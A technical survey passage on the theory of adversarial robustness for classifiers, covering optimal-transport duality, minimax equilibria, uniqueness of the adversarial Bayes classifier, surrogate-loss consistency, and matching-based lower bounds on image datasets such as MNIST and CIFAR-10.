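The classifiers certified so far came from formulas or from following a boundary as the budget grew. In practice one trains a model that gives each input x a score f(x), and the classifier assigns label 1 if the score is positive. The error rate cannot guide the training, because a small change in the scores usually leaves it unchanged and its derivative is zero. Training therefore minimises a surrogate loss φ, which penalises scores with the wrong sign and falls towards zero as the score becomes more confidently right. The hinge loss φ(a) = max(1 − a, 0) and the exponential loss φ(a) = e^(−a) are two common choices, and both are convex. Against an adversary, the quantity to minimise is the adversarial surrogate risk

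R_φ,ε(f) = w0·E0[max φ(−f(x′))] + w1·E1[max φ(f(x′))]

where E0 and E1 are averages over the two classes and each maximum is over the points x′ within ε of the input.

Whether a low surrogate risk guarantees a low adversarial risk depends on the data. Describing the dual problem in terms of the data the adversary produces helps show how, because this description works for any loss.

### The adversary's choice of two distributions

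The ∞-Wasserstein distance W∞(p, q) is the smallest δ for which some coupling of p and q moves no mass farther than δ. An adversary with budget ε can therefore turn class 0 into any distribution q0 with W∞(p0, q0) ≤ ε, and class 1 into any q1 with W∞(p1, q1) ≤ ε. The adversary can place at most p0(A^ε) of the class-0 mass in a fixed decision region A. Pydi and Jog prove that if A is a Borel set, the adversary can reach this maximum by sending each input to a single destination, so it gains nothing by splitting an input's mass.

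The ordinary error of A on the attacked data, w0·q0(A) + w1·q1(A^c), is thus at most R_ε(A). The Bayes classifier for the attacked data minimises this error, so the Bayes error of any allowed pair (q0, q1) is a lower bound on the adversarial risk of every classifier.

A coupling yields such a pair of attacked distributions, q0 and q1. For each pair of inputs within 2ε of each other, we move both to their midpoint, so neither moves more than ε. We leave all other mass in place. The attacked classes then share all of the matched mass, and every classifier errs on one copy of it, so the Bayes error is at least the matched mass. Conversely, we can get a coupling from q0 and q1 by pairing the mass where they overlap and tracing it back to where it started. Both inputs in a pair moved at most ε, so they started within 2ε of each other. The best bound from attacked distributions therefore equals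 the best bound from couplings.

In the six-point example with ε = 0.5, the optimal coupling pairs 1 with 1.5 and 2.5 with 3. Moving each pair to its midpoint puts class 0 at 0, 1.25 and 2.75, and class 1 at 1.25, 2.75 and 6. Any classifier must then make one error at 1.25 and another at 2.75, so the Bayes error is 2/6, which equals the optimal adversarial risk.

### Minimax theorems and equilibria

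We can view the problem as a game in which the classifier wants a low error and the adversary a high one. The minimax theorem states that the order of play does not affect the value:

max over (q0, q1) of min over A = min over A of max over (q0, q1)

Both sides refer to the error w0·q0(A) + w1·q1(A^c). The left side is the largest Bayes error the adversary can force, and the right side is the optimal adversarial risk. Pydi and Jog prove three versions:

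| Setting | Class weights | What the theorem guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary space with any norm | any | equality, an optimal region and an optimal attack |
| Complete separable metric space with midpoints | equal | equality and an optimal attack |
| Complete separable metric space with midpoints | unequal | equality |

When an optimal region and an optimal attack both exist, they form a pure Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing only its own choice. In the other two settings, there are choices arbitrarily close to an equilibrium. Pydi and Jog contrast this with Pinot and colleagues' finding that no equilibrium exists when a penalty on the adversary's moves replaces the fixed budget.

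In their proofs, Pydi and Jog use the midpoint construction for metric spaces and a 1973 theorem by Huber and Strassen about robust statistical tests for ordinary space. The theorem applies because the set function v(A) = p0(A^ε) satisfies v(A ∪ B) + v(A ∩ B) ≤ v(A) + v(B).

Frank states the equilibrium as two conditions that certify a region and an attack together:

1. The attack is the worst one for A, so that q0(A) = p0(A^ε) and q1(A^c) = p1((A^c)^ε).
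2. A is a Bayes classifier for the attacked data.

The second condition alone is not enough. In the six-point example, a classifier that assigns label 1 at 1.25 and 6 and label 0 at 0 and 2.75 is a Bayes classifier for the attacked data. On the original data, it is vulnerable at 1 and 3. It must also be vulnerable at 1.5 or 2.5, since these are within 2ε of each other, so its adversarial risk is at least 3/6. Training on data from a worst-case attack can therefore produce a classifier that a different attack defeats.

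### Which regions have a well-defined risk

As noted earlier, the expansion of a Borel region A may not be Borel. One simple fix is to use the closed expansion, which contains every point whose distance to A is at most ε, even if no point of A is that close. If A is the open interval from 0 to 1, the closed expansion includes −ε, but an adversary there would have to move slightly more than ε to enter A. Pydi and Jog keep the exact expansion and extend the distributions so that they assign probabilities to more sets. They also treat general losses, where the worst-case loss over a ball may not be measurable for the same reason.

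The result is stated for Lebesgue-measurable regions and all class distributions, but it requires the distributions to have densities. Suppose class 0 is uniform on a segment in the plane, and let N be a subset of the segment that has no well-defined length. Copy N to a parallel line at distance ε. The copy has zero area, so it is Lebesgue measurable, but under a Euclidean adversary its expansion meets the segment exactly in N, whose probability is undefined.

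Universally measurable sets, to which every probability distribution can assign a probability, avoid this problem. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2021) prove in *On the Existence of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)* that expanding such a set gives another universally measurable set, so a region in this class stays universally measurable however many times it is expanded and eroded.

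### Budgets on average movement

An adversary could instead have a budget in the p-Wasserstein distance W_p, which averages over the moved mass. W_p never exceeds W∞, so every attack with W∞ at most ε also fits a W_p budget of ε, and Pydi and Jog conclude that the W_p adversary is at least as strong. It can move some inputs by more than ε if it moves others by less.

To show that an adversary with a W_1 budget can be strictly stronger than the usual one, they take two equally common classes, with class 0 uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, class 1 concentrated at 0, and ε = 3/4. They give an optimal risk of 1/2 under the W_1 budget and 3/8 under the usual one. The 3/8 is wrong, because every class-0 input lies within 2ε = 1.5 of class 1, which makes the optimal risk 1/2 in both cases. Their value, ε/2, includes only the class-0 inputs up to ε and omits those the adversary can move into the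 region labelled 1.

For ε up to 1/2, the usual adversary can match class 1 with the class-0 inputs up to 2ε, so the optimal risk is ε, which is 1/4 at ε = 1/4. An adversary with a W_1 budget of 1/4 can spread class 1 evenly over the interval from 0 to 1/2 and compress class 0 onto the same interval. Each class moves by 1/4 on average, though some mass moves by 1/2. The classes are then identical, so the optimal risk is 1/2.

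### Existence of an optimal classifier

The duality theorem gives the infimum of the risk, but there may be no region that attains it. Awasthi and colleagues prove that in ordinary space, with any norm, some region does attain it if at least one class has a density. They take a sequence of regions whose risks approach the infimum and select a subsequence whose expansions converge except on a set of zero volume. A limit of these regions has a risk no higher than the infimum, so it attains it.

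They also show that one can choose an optimal region A in which every point belongs to some ε-ball inside A, though not necessarily one centred at that point. An input of class 1 is safe only if the whole ε-ball around it lies inside A, so points of A outside all such balls protect no input of class 1, and they may expose inputs of class 0. Eroding A by ε and then expanding it by ε removes these points without raising the risk.

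The extended version corrects the NeurIPS 2021 paper. Ryan Murray pointed out an error in the original's main theorem, caused by an incorrect definition of the ball property. The original also contained a false claim about measurability in general metric spaces and left out a density assumption and some norms. Frank uses a minimax theorem from her work with Jonathan Niles-Weed, which gives a Borel optimal region without assuming densities.

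### When the optimal classifier is unique

Without an adversary, two classifiers count as the same if they differ only on a set of probability zero. This does not work for adversarial risk, because relabelling even a single point can change it. Two classifiers can also differ on a set of positive probability and both be optimal, as in the earlier example where the labels in the middle of an interval did not affect the risk.

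Frank therefore calls two optimal regions equivalent up to degeneracy if every region between their intersection and their union is also optimal. The optimal classifier is unique up to degeneracy if all optimal regions are equivalent in this sense. The examples from earlier sections behave differently:

| Classes | Budgets at which uniqueness fails |
|---|---|
| N(−1, 1) and N(1, 1), equally common | every ε ≥ 1 |
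| N(−1, 1) and N(1, 1), weights 0.8 and 0.2 | none |
| Densities (1 + x)/2 and (1 − x)/2, weights 1/3 and 2/3 | only ε ≈ 0.225 |
| N(0, 1) and N(0, 4), weights 0.4 and 0.6 | only ε ≈ 0.106 |
| Uniform inputs on −1 to 1, label 1 with probability 1/4 left of zero and 3/4 right of it | every ε > 0 |

In the first row, the two constant classifiers tie from ε = 1 onwards. In the third and fourth rows, uniqueness fails only at the budget where the optimal classifier becomes constant. Frank observes that with unequal weights uniqueness often fails at only a few budgets, but does not fully explain why.

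She also gives two equivalent tests for uniqueness when the classes have densities and ε is positive. The first is that all optimal regions expose the same amount of class-0 mass. The second is that there is an optimal attack after which the two weighted densities are equal only on a set of probability zero. If η(x) is the probability of label 1 at x after the attack, every optimal classifier must assign label 1 where η is above ½ and label 0 where it is below, so optimal classifiers can differ only where η equals ½.

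### Duality for surrogate losses

In *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, Frank (2025) restates a duality theorem that she and Niles-Weed proved for surrogate losses. The lowest adversarial surrogate risk equals the lowest ordinary surrogate risk on the attacked data, maximised over the same allowed pairs (q0, q1) as before. Both the minimum and the maximum are attained if scores may be infinite.

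On fixed attacked data we can choose the best score at each point separately. The lowest expected loss there, C(η), depends only on η:

| Loss | C(η) |
|---|---|
| 0–1 error | min(η, 1 − η) |
| Hinge | 2·min(η, 1 − η) |
| Exponential | 2·√(η(1 − η)) |

For the hinge loss, the adversary's problem is the same as for the 0–1 error, apart from a factor of 2. For other losses the problems differ, but Frank proves that every optimal attack for the surrogate loss is also optimal for the 0–1 error. The Bayes error after such an attack is therefore the exact optimal adversarial risk.

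The converse is false, because an attack can be optimal for the 0–1 error but not for the exponential loss. Suppose the classes are N(−1, 1) and N(1, 1), equally common, with ε = 0.5. One optimal attack for the 0–1 error moves matched pairs to their midpoints and leaves the other points in place. Another shifts each class by 0.5 towards the other, giving N(−0.5, 1) and N(0.5, 1). Both lead to a Bayes error of 0.309, but the minimum exponential risk is 0.824 under the midpoint attack and 0.882 under the shift.

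The shift is optimal for the exponential loss, and the proof has the same form as an optimality certificate. The best score for the shifted classes is f(x) = x/2. Since this score increases with x, the adversary's worst attack on it is the shift itself, which moves all of class 0 right and all of class 1 left by the full budget. The surrogate risk of f therefore equals the lower bound of 0.882 from the attack. Frank uses this argument for Gaussian classes, but the condition on the budget is printed backwards in her text, and the shift works when ε is below half the distance between the means.

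The 1973 theorem of Huber and Strassen suggests why the implication goes only one way. It provides a single attack that is the most damaging for every relative weighting of the two kinds of error. A loss such as the exponential loss behaves like an average over all these weightings, so an attack can be optimal for it only if it is optimal for essentially all of them, including equal weighting. The midpoint attack is tailored to equal weighting and is less damaging than the optimal attack for other weightings.

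### How a low surrogate risk can mislead

If a score f exactly minimises the adversarial surrogate risk for a convex loss with a negative slope at zero, then the classifier that assigns label 1 where f is positive is globally optimal for the 0–1 error. Under an optimal attack for the surrogate loss, the two risks agree, so almost every input moves to a point in its ball where the loss is largest. If f has the wrong sign anywhere in the ball, it must also have the wrong sign at that point, so the attack is also the worst one for the classifier. The score at each destination must also be the best one for the local η, so it is positive where η is above ½ and negative where η is below ½. The attack and the classifier therefore satisfy Frank's two conditions for an equilibrium.

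Training, however, only approaches the minimum. A loss is adversarially consistent for a data distribution if, whenever the surrogate risk approaches its minimum, the adversarial risk does too. Meunier and colleagues found in 2022 that no convex loss is consistent for every distribution. Frank gives a small example. On the line, let both classes be uniform on the interval from −ε to ε and equally common. The classes are identical, so the optimal adversarial risk is ½, and the lowest surrogate risk is φ(0), which the score f = 0 attains. Now consider

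f_n(x) = −1/n at x = 0, and 1/n everywhere else

The adversary can move every input to zero, where the label is 0, and also to a point with label 1. It can therefore cause an error on every input, so the adversarial risk is 1 for all n. But no score is farther than 1/n from zero, so the surrogate risk is φ(−1/n), which tends to φ(0). With the hinge loss and n = 100, the surrogate risk is 1.01, which is 0.01 above its minimum, while the adversarial risk is twice the optimum.

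Identical classes are an extreme case, but the last row of the uniqueness table shows the same failure in a problem that can be learned. At ε = 0.1, the optimal attack makes the classes equally dense between −0.1 and 0.1. For the exponential loss, an optimal score is −0.44 to the left of this stretch, 0 on it and 0.44 to the right. Suppose training instead gives 0.01 on the left half of the stretch and −0.01 on the right half:

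| Score between −0.1 and 0.1 | Adversarial surrogate risk | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.925 | 0.325 |
| 0.01, then −0.01 | 0.926 | 0.400 |

The second score creates two extra boundaries for the adversary to exploit, and these hardly affect the surrogate risk. The example shows only that a nearly minimal surrogate risk does not rule out such a score, not whether a particular training method would end up at one.

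*Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* proves that, when the classes have densities, a convex loss that is consistent without an adversary is adversarially consistent if and only if the optimal classifier is unique up to degeneracy. If η equals ½ on a set of positive probability, the best score can be zero there, and tiny errors in the score then determine the labels.

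One of two ways around the problem is to move the cut-off. In the last example, assigning label 1 only to scores above 0.2 gives a threshold at 0.1, which is optimal. Frank reports that in 2023 Li and Telgarsky proved a bound for convex losses that holds if one may choose the cut-off after training.

The other is to give up convexity. A loss is adversarially consistent for every distribution exactly when C(½) is below φ(0), meaning that some nonzero score has a lower average loss than a score of zero when both labels are equally likely. A convex loss cannot satisfy this, because the average of φ(a) and φ(−a) is at least φ(0). The ρ-margin loss min(1, max(1 − a/ρ, 0)) does, since C(½) = ½ and φ(0) = 1. This loss is never below the 0–1 error, and its lowest adversarial surrogate risk equals the optimal adversarial risk, so the excess adversarial risk is at most the excess surrogate risk. However,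 the loss is flat for negative a, so misclassified inputs provide no gradient for training.

### How close to optimal a trained classifier must be

Consistency concerns only the limit. Frank also bounds the excess adversarial risk, R_ε(f) − R*_ε, by the excess surrogate risk δ, the amount by which the surrogate risk of f exceeds its minimum. If the optimal adversarial risk is zero, the bound is δ/φ(0). Otherwise, suppose that after some optimal attack for the surrogate loss, η differs from ½ by at least α everywhere. Then

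R_ε(f) − R*_ε ≤ ((3 + √5)/2) · δ / (φ(0) − C(½ − α))

provided the denominator is positive. In one of Frank's examples, inputs are uniform on two intervals at least 2ε apart, with label 1 having probability 1/4 on the left interval and 3/4 on the right. The adversary gains nothing by moving any input, so α = 1/4. For the hinge loss the excess adversarial risk is then at most 5.24·δ. The example with no gap has the same label probabilities on the original data but admits no such bound, because the attack brings η to ½ in the middle. What guarantees a gap around ½ after the attack is an open question, except when the optimal adversarial risk is zero.

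If η can come arbitrarily close to ½ but equals it only with probability zero, Frank proves a weaker bound that depends on how much attacked data has η near ½. For the classes N(−1, 1) and N(1, 1) under the shift attack, the share of data with η within 0.05 of ½ is 5% at ε = 0, 14% at ε = 0.5, 68% at ε = 0.9 and 100% at ε = 1, where uniqueness fails.

Let H(u) be the smallest concave function that is at least the share of attacked data with η within u of ½. For the hinge loss and small δ, the bound is

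R_ε(f) − R*_ε ≤ 6·[u + √(2e·H(u)·ln(1/(2H(u))))], where u = δ/6

This bound guarantees convergence but is very loose. For equally common classes N(−0.5, 1) and N(0.5, 1) with ε = 0.25, the optimal adversarial risk is 0.401. An excess surrogate risk of 0.001 then gives a bound above 1, which every classifier satisfies. Guaranteeing an adversarial risk within about 0.05 of the optimum requires an excess surrogate risk as small as one in a million, although even a constant classifier is within 0.1. Frank attributes the factor of 6 to the method of proof and leaves open whether the bounds are the best possible.

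The earlier bound from matched mass holds for any training loss, so a coupling can give a much sharper guarantee for a particular trained classifier.

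## Image datasets: lower bounds compared with trained networks

Nobody knows the true class densities of real images, so we have no formula to help us guess a classifier or a coupling. But a dataset is a finite set of points, and for finite sets the maximum matching gives the optimal adversarial risk exactly. In 2019, two groups computed this risk for standard image datasets, and one of them compared it with the performance of adversarially trained networks.

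### The computation

For k images from each of two classes, the lowest possible adversarial risk can be computed without a network, from the distances between images of opposite class in the adversary's norm. If the largest matching among the pairs at most 2ε apart has M pairs, the lowest risk on these 2k images is M/(2k), provided that the adversary may use any pixel value between 0 and 1.

With 2,000 images per class, there are four million distances between pairs of images from opposite classes. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 values, so computing the distances takes about 12 billion subtractions, which are needed only once for all budgets. Bhagoji and colleagues then passed the table of zeros and ones to a general assignment solver from the software library SciPy. Such solvers need on the order of k³ steps in the worst case, which is 8 billion for k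 = 2,000.

A matching algorithm needs to consider only the pairs of points that are close. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020) gives a running time proportional to q·n·√n for n points per class, where q is the average number of close partners per point. With 2,000 images per class and ten close partners each, this is about a million steps. Raising the budget only adds pairs, so the algorithm can extend the matching for the previous budget.

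### Networks trained in 2019

Bhagoji and colleagues used MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. They took 2,000 training images of class 3 and 2,000 of class 7 from each dataset. In CIFAR-10, these classes are cats and horses. They report that other pairs of classes gave similar results. The adversary could change each image by up to a given Euclidean (ℓ2) distance.

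The networks were trained adversarially, which means that each step attacks the current network and then trains it on the attacked images. Both training and testing used projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly changes the image in the direction that raises the loss and moves it back into the ε-ball whenever it leaves.

| Dataset | Network | Accuracy without an adversary | ℓ2 budget beyond which training failed |
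|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3-layer convolutional network | 99.9% | 3.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 3-layer convolutional network | 99.9% | 4.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 97% | 1.5 |

The paper doesn't name the dataset for the last budget, but CIFAR-10 is the only one left. Spread evenly over an image, a budget of 3.8 changes every MNIST pixel by 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, while a budget of 1.5 changes every CIFAR-10 value by 0.027, or about 7/255. The adversary could instead use the 3.8 to turn 14 black MNIST pixels fully white.

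Even where training converged, the networks' error was above the lower bound. The gap widened as the budget grew and was largest on CIFAR-10. Bhagoji and colleagues think training failed at larger budgets because much of the attacked data then lies close to the decision boundary.

The true gap may be larger than the measured one, because PGD does not always find the worst perturbation and so gives only a lower bound on the network's adversarial risk. The attacks used the same data as the matching, so the whole gap comes from the network and its training, and none of it from a weak coupling. The networks date from 2019, so their gaps provide little evidence of what later training methods achieve.

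Pydi and Jog ran the same computation for classes 3 and 5 of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN (photographed house numbers) and CIFAR-10, using 5,000 images per class from the first three datasets. For CIFAR-10, the optimal risk on the images was still 0 at an ℓ2 budget of 3. Bhagoji and colleagues used a different pair of classes, but the comparison suggests that adversarial training failed at half this budget, even though a perfectly robust classifier of the training images exists at the full budget.

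### Why ℓ∞ bounds are usually zero

Two images are far apart in the ℓ∞ norm if they differ strongly in even one pixel value, and images with hundreds or thousands of values nearly always do. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, Bhagoji and colleagues found a lower bound on the risk of almost exactly 0 at every budget they tried below 0.5. At 0.5, the adversary can turn any image into uniform grey, so the optimal risk is ½. Adversarial training worked up to a budget of 0.4 on MNIST and 0.3 on Fashion-MNIST.

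On CIFAR-10 they found a positive lower bound only for budgets above 0.2, while the defences of the time had shown robustness only up to 0.1. Pydi and Jog's bound for classes 3 and 5, cats and dogs, is 0 for budgets up to 40/255 (0.157). Every cat image in the data therefore differs from every dog image by more than 80/255 in at least one pixel value.

The CIFAR-10 network mentioned at the start is 71% accurate at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. One cannot subtract a two-class bound on training images from its error, because the network sorts ten classes and robust accuracy is normally measured on test images. But Pydi and Jog also report very similar results for other pairs of classes. If images of different classes are always more than 16/255 apart, some classifier labels all ten classes correctly on the training images at a budget of 8/255. The ten-class lower bound on those images is then zero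 and explains none of the network's 29% error.

### Adding noise to the images

A bound of zero is of little use, and Pydi and Jog doubted that it holds for the true distribution of images. They therefore replaced each image with a Gaussian cloud centred on it, which imitates the common practice of training on noisy copies. Their coupling first matches the images and then applies the shift coupling for Gaussian classes within each matched pair. If the images in a pair are δ apart and the noise has standard deviation σ in every pixel value, the pair contributes

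Q( (δ/2 − ε)/σ )

or ½ if δ/2 is at most ε. The bound is the average of these contributions.

When the noise level σ is half the mean distance between images of opposite classes, the bound for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 budget of 3 rises from 0 to 0.25. Most of this increase comes from the noise, because a pair at the mean distance contributes Q(1), or 0.159, even without an adversary. In each pixel value, the noise is about 28 times as large as the typical difference between two images of opposite classes.

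The lower bound of 0.25 on adversarial error for CIFAR-10 at this budget applies to noisy *test* images. Pydi and Jog conclude from it that no algorithm can have a lower error, even if it trains on noisy copies, but the bound does not limit training with noise. Adding the same noise to both images of a pair leaves their distance unchanged, so noise can raise the optimal risk but never lower it, and a lower bound for noisy images need not hold for clean ones. The calculation does not rule out a classifier that trains on noisy copies and has zero adversarial risk on the original images.

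The bound for the noisy distribution itself could be higher. When no two images are within 2ε of each other, the first step ranks all matchings equally, although pairing nearby images would give larger contributions. One could instead choose the matching that maximises the sum of these contributions.

### From the sample to the distribution

Let R̂ be the optimal adversarial risk on a random sample of n labelled images, and R* the optimal adversarial risk on the distribution they come from. A classifier that is optimal for the distribution has risk R* on the sample on average, and the sample's own optimum can only be lower. Therefore

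E(R̂) ≤ R*

and the computed bound is valid on average. It also tends to rise with more data. The risk on n + 1 images is the average of the risks on the n + 1 smaller samples that leave out one image each, and each of these smaller samples can choose its own best classifier, so E(R̂) never falls as n grows.

An unlucky sample could still give too high a value, but not by much. Replacing one image changes the largest matching by at most one pair, and therefore R̂ by at most 1/n. By McDiarmid's inequality for functions of independent data, R̂ exceeds its mean by more than √(ln 20/(2n)) with probability at most 5%. This margin is 0.019 for the 4,000 images of Bhagoji and colleagues. If the images are a random sample, subtracting 0.02 from the computed value gives a lower bound for the whole distribution with 95% confidence.

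The serious error is that the bound computed from a sample can be far below the true optimum. Suppose both classes follow the same standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions. The labels are then pure chance, so every classifier has an error of ½ even without an adversary. Independent draws from this distribution are about 78 apart, give or take 1, so in a sample of 4,000 practically no two points are within 60 of each other. At ε = 30, where 2ε = 60, the computed bound is therefore 0 instead of ½.

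A classifier that attains the bound on this sample memorises it, giving label 1 within distance 30 of each class-1 point in the sample and label 0 everywhere else. New points are almost never near the sample points, so the classifier labels nearly all of them 0 and is wrong half the time. The same could be true of the classifiers that attain the bounds for images. An optimality certificate computed from a dataset applies only to the images in that dataset.

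More data improves the estimate of the transport cost slowly. Dohmatob concludes from a 2015 result of Harel and Mannor that the number of samples needed generally grows exponentially with the dimension. Pydi and Jog left better convergence rates as an open problem.

### Limit theorems and the hard budget

A central limit theorem would describe the random error of R̂ more precisely than McDiarmid's inequality. Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, prove two such theorems, but for an adversary that can move an input any distance t instead of being confined to a norm ball. Each move incurs a penalty, such as (t/ε)^r with a fixed r above 1, and the value of the game is the classifier's error minus these penalties.

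Their first theorem is that √n times the difference between the sample value and its expectation approaches a normal distribution, whose variance is the variance of the optimal dual prices over the labelled data. Since these prices lie between 0 and 1, the standard deviation of the sample value is at most about 1/(2√n), or 0.008 for 4,000 images. The theorem requires the prices to be unique. Kim and Kwon prove uniqueness for two classes that have densities and connected supports, except when the optimal plan pairs all the mass.

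The first theorem gives no information about the bias, because it compares the sample value with its own expectation. The second theorem compares the sample value with the value for the distribution, but only after adding noise to both the sample and the distribution. As with Pydi and Jog's clouds, the noise can raise the value, so the result does not apply to clean images.

Both theorems assume that the penalty for moving a point is a strictly convex function of the displacement. A hard budget violates this assumption because the penalty is zero inside the ball and infinite outside it. Kim and Kwon explain the exclusion with a three-class example in which the optimal risk jumps, but two classes are enough to show the jump. When each class is a single point, the optimal risk is ½ if the points are exactly 2ε apart and 0 if they are any farther apart.

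Kim and Kwon's results are still of some use for the hard budget, because the value of their game never exceeds R*. With a penalty of (t/ε)^r for moving an input a distance t, the adversary does best to move two paired inputs to their midpoint, so a pair at distance δ counts as 1 − 2(δ/2ε)^r instead of 1. For r = 20, a pair at distance 1.8ε counts as 0.76. Only pairs closer than 2ε are worth moving, and each counts for no more than it does under the hard budget. A lower confidence limit for their game is therefore also valid for a norm ball. This adds little to the image bounds, since McDiarmid's inequality already gives such a limit directly.

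For the norm ball, R̂ converges to R* at every budget where R* is continuous. In a large sample, one can match nearly all of the distribution to sample points a short distance away, and so turn an optimal coupling for a slightly smaller budget into a coupling of the sample for the full budget. This argument does not give a rate of convergence.

Kim and Kwon show that, in their game, the classifier that is optimal on a sample of n points has an expected excess risk on the underlying distribution of at most a constant times n^(−1/d) in d ≥ 3 dimensions. In 3,072 dimensions, halving this bound requires 2^3072 times as much data. If the data are bounded and lie on a lower-dimensional set, the dimension of that set replaces d in the bound, but even in 20 dimensions, halving it requires about a million times as much data.

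### Bounds that need no sample

Dohmatob avoids sampling by making assumptions about how widely each class spreads. His bounds, like those from matching, can be positive even when a classifier makes no errors on unperturbed inputs, whereas earlier theories often derived vulnerability to an adversary from those errors.

Choose a centre for each class, let D be the distance between the two centres, and let α(t) be a bound on the probability that an input is farther than t from the centre of its class. Dohmatob counts only pairs within ε of each other. With pairs up to 2ε apart, as the duality theorem allows, his first bound becomes

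R*_ε ≥ ½ − α(ε − D/2)

for equally common classes. An input within ε − D/2 of its centre can travel to that centre and then halfway to the other one without exceeding the budget. The adversary can therefore bring most of both classes to a single point, where the classifier must fail on one of them. This argument even gives the slightly better bound ½ − ½·α(ε − D/2), because the inputs near one centre can all be paired with inputs near the other.

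Dohmatob's example has Gaussian classes with standard deviation σ in each of d features and an ℓ∞ adversary, for which α(t) = 2d·exp(−t²/(2σ²)). His printed bound omits the minus sign in the exponent. With 3,072 features, the corrected bound above becomes positive only when ε exceeds D/2 by 4.3σ. In the exact solution for Gaussian classes, the optimal risk is already ½ at ε = D/2, so the bound is very loose here.

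His second bound requires only an average. If V is the mean squared distance of an input from its class centre, averaged over the two classes, the version for pairs up to 2ε apart is

R*_ε ≥ ½ · [1 − V/(ε − D/2)²]

for ε above D/2. Other powers of the distance give similar bounds, and a related choice gives the Wasserstein bound that Pydi and Jog also found. The bound is positive only if ε exceeds D/2 + √V. Such a budget is enough to turn a typical image into the average image of its class and then move it halfway to the other class's average, so the bound says nothing about the small changes that make adversarial examples surprising.

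A third bound comes from shifting every point in one class by the same vector, as in the Gaussian coupling. Dohmatob calls the best shift a universal perturbation because it works against every classifier. He suggests that practitioners train normally on attacked data instead of using adversarial training, but the six-point example showed that a classifier trained this way can still fail against a different attack.

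### More than two classes

With several classes, the matching problem becomes a problem about the classifier's guarantees. The classifier may choose labels at random, and g(x) is the probability it guarantees of choosing the correct label for image x, whatever the adversary does. If the adversary can move several images from different classes to the same place, the classifier's probabilities for their labels there sum to at most 1, so the guarantees for those images also sum to at most 1.

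*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) summarises earlier work showing that no other constraints matter. The optimal adversarial risk is 1 minus the largest average g can have while satisfying these constraints. For two classes, the constraints concern only close pairs, the best guarantees can all be 0 or 1, and the images with guarantee 0 form the smallest vertex cover.

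Ten classes with 1,000 images each can form up to 1,000^10 groups of ten to check. A practical alternative is to use only the constraints for small groups, such as pairs and triples. Dropping constraints can only raise the guarantees, so the result is still a valid lower bound on risk, but it may be below the optimal risk. In Kim and Kwon's three-class example, each class sits on one point and the adversary can move all three points to a common place. The constraints for pairs alone allow a guarantee of ½ for each point, which gives a bound of ½. Adding the constraint for all three reduces each guarantee to ⅓ and raises the bound to ⅔, which is the optimal risk.

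### Bounds for cross-entropy

Networks are usually trained with the cross-entropy loss, which is −ln v when the network gives the correct class probability v. García Trillos and García Trillos show that this loss keeps the same constraints on g but replaces the average of 1 − g with the average of −ln g as the quantity to minimise. Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues had already published lower bounds on cross-entropy in 2021, although the 2025 paper describes the earlier transport framework as restricted to the 0–1 loss.

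Since −ln g is never smaller than 1 − g, a lower bound for the 0–1 loss is also valid for cross-entropy, but it can be much too low. Suppose one image of class 0 lies within 2ε of three images of class 1, and those three are not that close to any other image of class 0. Under the 0–1 loss, the best choice is to let the single image be misclassified, for an average loss of 0.25. Under cross-entropy, a guarantee of 0 for that image would make the loss infinite, so the best choice is a guarantee of ¼ for it and ¾ for the other three, for an average loss of 0.56.

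For finite data this is a convex problem with one unknown per image. García Trillos and García Trillos solved it for three classes of 20 points each, drawn from Gaussians in the plane centred at (−2, 2), (2, 2) and (−2, −2). Once the budget is large enough for the adversary to make all three classes indistinguishable, the lowest possible cross-entropy levels off at ln 3, about 1.10, and the lowest 0–1 risk levels off at ⅔. As with matching, the solution provides both the bound and a classifier that attains it.
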